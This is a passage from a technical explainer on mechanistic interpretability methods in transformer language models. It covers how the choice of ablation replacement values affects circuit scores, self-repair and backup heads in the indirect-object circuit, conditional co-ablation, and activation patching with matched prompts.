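Some of the improvement from optimal ablation may come from the constants it fits rather than from the circuit. Checking whether the circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes is a harder test. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), optimal ablation improved the agreement between model and circuit for some circuits on the docstring task, in which a model completes a Python function's documentation with the right argument name, but large gaps remained on the indirect-object task.

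### How far circuit scores move

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its components and replace everything else. They report the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains, and often call it faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier works and found that no two were the same.

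Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their indirect-object circuit, replacing removed activations with means at specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues used values from random prompts instead, the score was systematically lower. Replacing individual edges instead of whole heads raised the median well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Computing the mean from more prompts also gave higher scores. With the procedure fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts still spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit fails on many prompts.

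The clearest case of spoofing comes from a circuit for sports facts in Pythia 2.8B. The model has to complete a prompt saying that an athlete "plays the sport of" with football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced every activation with its mean, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used values from a paired prompt instead, accuracy was 0%, and the circuit also scored 0%. The paired prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement values supplied a wrong answer. Accuracy far below chance is a sign that a replacement is adding information as well as removing it. Miller and colleagues note that this does not refute the original circuit research, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact.

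Zeroing everything outside a circuit may make the circuit look more capable than it is, because it also removes components that push against the answer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) kept eight single neurons or attention channels at one token position of a model built like GPT-2 small and zeroed all the others there. Those eight were enough to produce the same token as the intact model, whereas eight random ones were not enough on any of 115 predictions. Across Oskin's 18 models, the median push against the predicted token was seven times the net push towards it, and zeroing removes most of that opposition. Zeroing also shrinks the vector that layer normalisation rescales, which increases the effect of the remaining components.

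*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that in newer models, too, a circuit's score depends on what replaces the removed activations. Its circuits were found by a search that used activations from corrupted prompts as replacements. When tested with mean ablation instead, docstring circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after the replacement changed generally kept most of the model's edges, so there was less to replace.

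The measured effect of a single component can also depend on what replaces it. In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a researcher looked for the attention head behind an SAE latent that responds to a repeated word. Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 cut the latent's activity by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head reported. Replacing the same head with its mean raised the activity by 7%, and no head changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation. The likely explanation is that head 3 adds a roughly constant amount in the latent's direction, as H does in the toy network, and that its variation from prompt to prompt contributes little. For another latent, replacing head 6 with either zero or its mean cut the activity by about 30%. This is a small experiment on one layer of one model, but it shows that zeroing alone can easily suggest a simple explanation that mean ablation doesn't support.

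The choice of replacement often makes no difference. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small was the most important of 24 groups of components for recalling facts, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used prompts whose examples add 1 to every sum, so the model learns to give answers that are off by one. Ablating the heads behind this behaviour reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised answers giving the ordinary sum to 100%, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values from matched prompts.

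### When zero is the right value

The argument against replacing the output of a head or an MLP layer with zero is that nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for it. SAE training does make zero neutral for a latent, because it means the latent is off, as most are on any given input. This defense of zero is weaker for a latent that is active on nearly every input, since zero is then a rare value for it too.

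Zero is also close to neutral for many individual neurons inside attention heads. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that most of these neurons have activations distributed roughly symmetrically around 0, while a minority have their peak elsewhere or have two peaks. They proposed peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replaces the removed activation with the centre of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron stays at a default value until something relevant occurs. For a neuron with two peaks, the mean may fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

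Pochinkov and colleagues then replaced a random half of these neurons. Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. It fell to between 18% and 27% with activations from random text. In a vision model, the results for peaks, means and zeros were indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zeros did better than peaks once 90% of the neurons were replaced. Peak ablation is therefore a low-compute way to guess at a harmless constant, and it has a small advantage in some models. These experiments measured only how much damage each value does, not whether using it identifies the right neurons.

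Training can also make zero a neutral replacement. If developers randomly switch off components during training (dropout), later layers adapt to treat zeros as missing information. But Li and Janson point out that this training also rewards spreading the same computation over many components, which makes each one seem unimportant by itself.

Zeroing suits some questions even where zero is an unnatural value, such as which heads an engineer can delete to save computation, or what it takes to rebuild a behaviour from scratch. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zeroing if the circuit should include the components that make the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only those that determine which name. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero in its main experiments because mean ablation barely distinguished two sets of heads in preliminary tests, where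 ablating either set lowered benchmark performance from about 60 to about 50. Separating the sets more clearly does not make zeroing more accurate, and the paper treats a large drop only as evidence of what happens when heads are removed completely.

### Zeros against corrupted values in automated searches

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) made the best-known direct comparison between zeros and values from corrupted prompts, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output, replacing one edge at a time and permanently removing every edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. They ran it with each kind of replacement and checked the surviving edges against known circuits, using the area under the curve (AUC) as the score. An AUC of 1 means that the search separated circuit edges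 from the others perfectly, and 0.5 is chance.

| Task | AUC with corrupted values | AUC with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than (completing "from 1517 to 15" with a later year) | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Tracr: proportion of x's in a list | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Corrupted values did better than zeros on the three tasks with trained language models, by a wide margin on the indirect-object task. Zeros did better on the two Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from known programs. The Tracr tests seem the most trustworthy, because the program shows exactly what the model computes.

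Miller and colleagues later traced this result to how the true circuit had been defined. In the proportion model, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that edge removes the position information and breaks the model, while copying its value from another input (resampling) changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, so their definition assumed zeroing. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling instead, and replaced edges in every method, ACDC and two rival algorithms all recovered it perfectly. The original result shows that a search does well when it uses the same replacement as the definition of the true circuit, not that zeroing finds circuits better.

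Zeros also did better on an induction task, in which a two-layer model has to repeat a pair of words it has seen before. The task had no known correct circuit to compare against, so Conmy and colleagues measured how closely each circuit's predictions matched the full model's. All the algorithms generally found closer matches with zeros. The researchers say the reason is unclear but suggest that zeros may disrupt components that work against the task. Zeros had the same advantage in a control model with shuffled weights, which should contain no induction circuit, so a close match under zeroing is weak evidence of having found one.

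### Choosing a replacement

Counterfactual values are the natural choice when matched prompts exist and the claim is about what differs between them. They keep the rest of the sentence's information, and they detect A, C and E in the toy network. An experimenter should check which answer the matched prompt favours, because the sports circuit's 0% would be easy to misread as a missing mechanism.

For a single component without matched prompts, the mean activation over a large set of task prompts is a default that takes little compute. Optimal constants are worth the extra training when the experiment replaces most of the model, because spoofing then accumulates over hundreds of components. They are less suitable for ruling out components one at a time, as C shows. Random draws keep each activation realistic, but a single draw pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, so the result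 needs to be averaged over many draws. Zero is the better starting point for SAE latents, for pruning, and for rebuilding a behaviour from scratch.

Researchers should use the same replacement to find a circuit and to evaluate it, and should report the replacement, the reference set and the token positions along with the score. Repeating the test with a second replacement takes little compute for a handful of components, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reran its main experiments with means for this reason. If zeroing has a large effect and substituting the mean has none, the component probably supplies a constant that later layers need. If a random draw does much more damage than the mean, the likely cause is spoofing, or an output that responds very unevenly to the activation. An effect that remains after both changes is a good candidate for closer study, unless removing an equally large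 random set of components also produces it.

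## How zeroing misses effects shared by several components

A better replacement value guards against removals that do too much damage. It is harder to notice the opposite error, where removing a component hardly changes the output even though the component contributes to it. B hid the effect of zeroing A in the toy network, and self-repair can hide a component's effect in language models.

### The backup heads

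The best-known case is in the indirect-object circuit, where three name-mover heads carry out the last step. At the end of the sentence, they attend mostly to the indirect object's name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with means to check whether they had overlooked other heads of this kind, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then measured again which heads were writing directly to the logits, and found several that write little to them directly in the intact model. They named the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one copies the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

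This discovery led Wang and colleagues to a stricter test of a circuit. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one, as the toy network needs only A or B, finding one of them is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Their completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model, and compares the average logit differences $F$ that remain:

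$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(\text{model} \setminus K)\big|.$$

If $C$ is one of the twin circuits and $K$ is all of it, removing $K$ leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still works, so the gap is large. The indirect-object circuit fails this test. Random choices of $K$ and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that built up $K$ head by head found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

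### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout had produced the backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

The study measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction, with every other layer held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and everything downstream is recomputed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because removing a layer deletes its direct contribution and may also break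 later layers.

When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated by adding more to the same prediction, which they compared to the Hydra growing new heads. Late MLP layers that had been suppressing the prediction also suppressed it less. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues warn against taking a weak ablation effect to mean that a component is unimportant, and they suspect that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation.

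### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this comparison into a definition for single components:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed component's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Removing it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the model has made up three fifths of the loss. A negative result for a head with a positive direct effect means that later components got worse as well, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

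"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" describes experiments that replaced attention heads' outputs, one head at a time, with values from unrelated text. Most used a million tokens of ordinary text per model. In several model families, the rest of the model compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads, usually only in part. This self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that the model did better without the head.

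The definition covers only direct effects. A head that works by changing where the name mover heads attend writes little to the logits itself, so this measure cannot show whether the model compensates when that head is removed.

Wang and colleagues used mean values and the other two groups used values from other prompts, so none of these discoveries depended on zeroing. Self-repair can affect any removal of a single component, because later components respond to the missing information whatever replaces it. Zeroing considerably strengthens one mechanism of self-repair, normalisation.

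### Four mechanisms

Backup heads and copy suppression both operate in the indirect-object task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero). When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, lower the logit of "Mary". Without the name movers, that prediction is weaker, so the two heads suppress "Mary" less and its logit recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair among downstream heads to these two heads.

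Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending more to a name and raising its logit when the name movers that copy it are removed. It is still unclear what triggers this response. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction for the predicted name from the name movers' output, most backup heads hardly reacted.

Anti-erasure is the counterpart of copy suppression in MLP neurons. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. If removing the first also stops the second from responding, the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the first component's direct effect was $x$. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons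 involved change with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an experimenter cannot simply remove a fixed list of them.

Normalisation repairs a loss without any component responding to it. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $s$ proportional to its length. If a removal in the last layer changes this factor to $s'$, the correct logit changes by

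$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

When $s'$ is smaller than $s$, everything left in the stream contributes more to the logits. If the correct logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and $s/s'$ is 1.02, zeroing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% rescaling therefore hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

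Removing a component usually shrinks the normalisation factor, because components that agree on a prediction tend to point the same way and taking one out shortens their sum. Rushing and Nanda tested this for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had its highest direct effect. The factor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, 98.75% when they used means and 100% when they used zeros. Across many layers, normalisation restored roughly 30% of a removed head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide. They advise experimenters to avoid zeroing or to hold the normalisation factor at its value in the intact model.

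Rescaling affects a logit difference less than a single logit. The same 2% rescaling adds only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average indirect-object logit difference of 3.56.

### Whether backups switch on

The word "backup" suggests a component that does nothing until another fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes this picture. Its researchers gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the margin between the two answers. They then varied those neurons' signal gradually, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much other directions, most of them downstream, contributed to the margin. If $r$ is such a direction, its contribution followed roughly a straight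 line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, so they supported the answer more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted two settings in between fairly well, whereas a component with a threshold would have produced a bend. On this account, the compensation is opposition to the main neurons that already exists in the intact model and weakens as their signal does. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed this linear pattern, all with negative slopes.

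Measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* support the same conclusion, although its researchers describe the backups as dormant. The eight backup heads together add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. When the researchers turned the name movers down in quarter steps, the average damage from removing a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

"Dormant" therefore exaggerates how inactive these heads are. However, the straight-line result comes from only one true-or-false task and one old circuit, and the researchers chose directions whose weights relate to words for truth and falsity. Removing a single component also still understates its role, whether its partner switches on or only stops holding back.

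Models never lose components in normal use, and nobody has established why they can compensate for such losses. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer corrects the model's current prediction, so a later head does whatever an earlier one left undone. They report that backup heads begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which supports this idea. But they also note, as evidence against it, that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be backed up.

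### Removing several components together

The direct remedy is to simultaneously remove the components suspected of sharing an effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports results for zeroing components together in the indirect-object task, on prompts where the intact model's logit difference is 2.57.

| Heads removed | Separate drops, added up | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
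| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Neither group seems to matter much alone, but the effect of removing both is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Random groups of the same size showed no such excess.

The name movers' direct effects had supplied 2.52 of the margin. After they were removed, the backups' contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Heads outside the documented backups, including the two that suppress copying, therefore offset about half of the loss. This may also explain why removing all eleven heads still leaves half of the margin.

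Removing components together has revealed shared effects in other work too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a model's weights to sort its attention heads into communities. It reports that replacing a whole community's outputs with their means damages the model's ability to continue repeated sequences far more than the sum of the damage from removing each head separately. The researchers repeated the community removal on six models from three families.

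Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort numbers. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one of the ten transformers, separate removals slightly improved accuracy, but joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what would be expected from the individual results, but this compares it with the average single drop, not with the sum of the single drops, so part of the ratio reflects how many components Ye removed. Accuracy on whole sequences can also collapse after several small losses, even if no component compensates for another.

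As in Khemais's example, a yes-or-no measure can make effects that add up look redundant. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models on images that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together flipped many answers, and 85.5% of those answers didn't flip when any one head was removed alone. But single removals did move the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the result can be explained without heads compensating for one another. In PaliGemma 3B the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

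When several components carry the same information, zeroing one may have little effect, so it is sometimes better to remove the information from all of them. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Deleting the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that carried it, worsened the model's predictions 148 times as much as deleting a random direction. SAE latents can also be redundant. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing 15 name-related latents together lowered GPT-2's logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33.

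### Conditional co-ablation

All of these tests require the experimenter to know which components to group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a way to search for the missing partners of a known set. In the procedure below, $S$ is the set that the experimenter already suspects, $u$ is a candidate partner, and $\ell_K$ denotes the model's logits when it runs without the components in $K$.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits $\ell_\emptyset$.
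2. Remove each candidate alone and record its effect, $\delta_u = \ell_\emptyset - \ell_{\{u\}}$.
3. Remove all of $S$ together and record $\ell_S$.
4. With $S$ still missing, remove each candidate as well and record its new effect, $\delta_{u|S} = \ell_S - \ell_{S\cup\{u\}}$.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown:

$$\text{score}_u = V(\delta_{u|S}) - V(\delta_u), \qquad V(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big].$$

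Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, $\bar v$ is the average of the logit changes $v_i$ weighted by those probabilities, and the expectation is over prompts. $V$ is therefore the variance of the logit changes. Adding the same amount to every logit does not affect $V$, tokens with very low probability under the intact model get little weight, and computing $V$ does not require a known right answer.

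The subtraction separates partners from components that matter whether or not the first component is removed. In the toy network, $V$ is the squared change in $y$. If A is removed first, B scores 1 because its effect grows from 0 to 1, while E scores 0 because its effect is 1 both before and after. If C is removed first, D scores −1 because its effect falls from 1 to 0.

No amount of care with single removals can replace this comparison in the worst case. The proof uses a small example in which

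$$\ell = \ell_{\text{base}} + \big(q + (1-q)\,b\big)\,w.$$

The vector $w$ is a push towards some answer, $q$ is 1 while $S$ is present and 0 without it, and $b$ is the backup's activation, normally 1. With $S$ present, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is 0. An irrelevant component with activation 1 that doesn't appear in the formula has the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as the backup, so any score that depends only on those three quantities must be the same for both. Without $S$, the bracket equals $b$, so removing the backup removes all of $w$, while removing the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

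A second result states exactly what the new effect adds to the old one. If $S$ contains a single component $s$, then

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s,$$

where $\delta_{\{u,s\}}$ is the effect of removing both. The right-hand side is their interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't add up to. For a larger set, the difference is the sum of the interactions between $u$ and every non-empty subset of $S$:

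$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}.$$

With three name movers, there are seven such terms. Three involve one name mover, three involve a pair, and one involves all three. Conditional co-ablation measures the sum of these terms without computing each one, but terms of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

### How well it finds the backups

The researchers supplied the three name movers as $S$ and used conditional co-ablation to rank GPT-2 small's other 141 heads. The ranking identified the eight documented backup heads with an AUC of 0.941 (chance is 0.5). Single ablation reached 0.603, and the best attribution method applied to the intact model reached 0.665. Replacing activations with means instead of zeros raised single ablation to 0.753 and conditional co-ablation to 0.974, so a better replacement value narrows the gap between the two methods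 but doesn't close it. Removing other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage and depth, gave an average AUC of only about 0.40.

The AUC of 0.941 overstates how precisely the method picks out the backups. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and six were in the top 20. The comparison with 0.665 also omits the simpler method of ranking heads by how closely their output strength correlates with that of the name movers, which reaches 0.93 without removing anything. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores computed for each component separately.

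The benchmark is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the name movers. The researchers testing conditional co-ablation therefore built a second list of five weak name-copying heads from the intact model alone. Conditional co-ablation recovered these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

A freezing test checks whether the selected heads produce the repair. It removes the name movers, then holds a chosen set of heads at their outputs from the intact model so that they cannot respond to the removal. Any further fall in the margin is repair that depended on their response. Freezing the documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, freezing conditional co-ablation's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

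These losses show that the selected heads matter to the repair, but they don't distinguish the backups from other heads. Freezing the eight heads picked by correlated output strength caused a loss of 1.97. Freezing the eight picked by the best intact-model attribution method caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Much of the repair happens outside the eight documented backups, as the direct effects also indicate.

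The method's main limitation is that the tester must supply $S$. A partial set can be enough, since one name mover alone gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. Evidence from outside this circuit is weak. The researchers measured repair by freezing individual heads in 12 settings, covering four types of removed head, and compared it with the method's ranking. The rank correlation averaged +0.123 and was positive in 11 of the 12 settings, which suggests a real relationship, but one too weak to identify particular heads without further tests.

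### Following up a null result

Some null results don't need a long investigation. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a component that matters far more than the rest will usually stand out even after partial repair. The risk of missing an important component is greatest on narrow tasks, where repair can be complete, and for components near the cut-off. The following checks are worth making when a claim depends on a component having no role.

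1. Use a continuous score such as the logit difference, and look separately at the inputs on which the component is most active or has its largest direct effect. Most heads matter on few tokens, so an average over ordinary text can hide them.
2. Repeat the removal with a mean or resampled value, and with the normalisation factors held at their intact values. If an effect appears only when they are held, rescaling was hiding it.
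3. Compare the drop with the component's direct effect. The name movers would stand out immediately, with a direct effect of 2.52 and a drop of 0.28. A small direct effect settles nothing, because the component may work through later ones.
4. Remove the component again while freezing suspected backups at their intact outputs. If the output now falls, they were compensating. Freezing everything downstream would also block the component's own indirect effects, so it is better to freeze a few suspects at a time. This check misses partners that were doing the same work all along: in the toy network, freezing B while removing A changes nothing.
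5. Remove the component together with likely partners, such as heads with similar attention patterns or other units that carry the same feature. Compare the damage with the sum of the separate effects and with the damage from random groups of the same size in the same layers.
6. If there are no obvious partners, run conditional co-ablation with the component as $S$, then test the highest-ranked candidates by freezing and joint removal.

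If these tests find no effect, they support only the claim that removing the component, alone or with the partners tested, had no measurable effect on these prompts. Testing every combination isn't possible even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about $9 \times 10^{15}$ groups of eleven. The indirect-object circuit has eleven name movers and documented backups in total.

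## Patching activations between matched inputs

Unlike zeroing, activation patching tests only what differs between two prompts. Noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run, is another form of removal. But denoising, which puts a clean value into a corrupted run, can reveal components that removal misses.

### The procedure

For the indirect-object task, the steps that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend look like this.

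1. Write a pair of prompts, such as the usual indirect-object sentence and a corrupted version that ends "Mary gave a drink to".
2. Choose the activations to patch, such as the output of each attention head.
3. Run the model on both prompts, saving the activations and the logit difference from each run.
4. Run the model on one of the prompts again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the other prompt. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.
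5. Record how far the logit difference has moved.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component, and average over many pairs.

For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this takes 146 runs of the model per pair in one direction and 290 in both.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from damaged text, patches only the prompts with replaced or misspelled words because its other kinds of damage change the token count. The model should also be able to do the task. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) discards every arithmetic problem that the model got wrong.

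Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads, neurons or SAE latents. Path patching, the finest-grained test, changes only what one component passes to one other component. It can therefore distinguish a head that acts through a later head from one that acts directly while the later head amplifies its signal.

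Raw changes are hard to compare between tasks, so researchers usually divide them by the gap between the two prompts' results, as in Che and Li's installation and removal fractions. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and −1.5 after copying a clean value into the corrupted run, the score is $1.5/6 = 0.25$. All three logit differences must use the clean prompt's answer, as they do in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters. Scores fall below 0 when a component works against the right answer.

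### The pair defines the test

When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode several facts, including that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark and that a location should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the second prompt determines which of these facts patching can locate. Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation would show where it processes the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would show where it selects the attribute to recall.

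The list of corruptions for the indirect-object task shows how finely a matched pair of inputs can separate properties. The clean sentence has the pattern "Mary and John … John".

| Change | Corrupted pattern | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the names but keep the structure | Alice and Bob … Bob | Which names occur |
| Repeat the other name | Mary and John … Mary | The answer's identity and its position |
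| Exchange the two names throughout | John and Mary … Mary | The answer's identity, but not its position |
| Break the repetition | Mary and John … Alice | Whatever depends on a name occurring twice |
| Use three unrelated names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of these properties |

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. It uses one set of corrupted prompts that moves the right answer to a different letter and another that changes the content of the right answer, to study the choice of answer and the choice of letter separately.

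The choice of input pair can determine which half of a circuit an experiment finds. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect the repeated name. S-inhibition heads pass on its position, so the name movers attend to the other name and copy it. Two negative name movers, the copy-suppressing heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower that other name's logit. Zhang and Nanda patched clean head outputs into corrupted runs and counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, the same metric detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads, probably because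 "Mary" no longer occurs in the corrupted sentence and a restored S-inhibition head can only redirect attention, not supply the missing name.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit. Prompts for confirming a circuit should vary everything the proposed explanation mentions.

### The choice of score

Both guides prefer the logit difference, mainly because components add to the residual stream and so change logits by roughly fixed amounts. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

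Using probability as the metric can also miss components that work against the answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs with the second name changed, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, short of the detection threshold of about −0.027, so probability missed it, although the logit difference had detected it. With three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was 0.0005, and the metric detected neither negative name mover.

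The choice of score can also change where a behaviour seems to happen. On factual prompts with swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that MLP layers had 4.33 times as much total effect at the subject's last token as at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times as much when they measured the logit difference. The probability results therefore give much stronger support to the view that models recall facts at the subject's last token.

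The logit difference can be misleading because the model favours the wrong answer in a corrupted run. A patch that merely damages the model lowers that answer's logit, which looks like a partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. They also warn that log probability stops rising once the model is nearly certain. Computing several scores from the same run takes almost no extra compute.

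### Noise in place of a second prompt

Causal tracing corrupts a run by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so it needs no second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) repeated the corrupted run in GPT-2 XL while restoring one hidden state to its clean value. They defined the total effect as the drop in the correct answer's probability caused by the noise, and a state's indirect effect as the increase in that probability when the state is restored.

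Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, which suggests that those states act through later MLPs. The researchers inferred that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject. Whether tracing also predicts the best place to edit a fact is a separate question.

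Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of facts, using both noise and swapped subjects, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, where it hardly stood out. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping numbers gave results up to four times as concentrated as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

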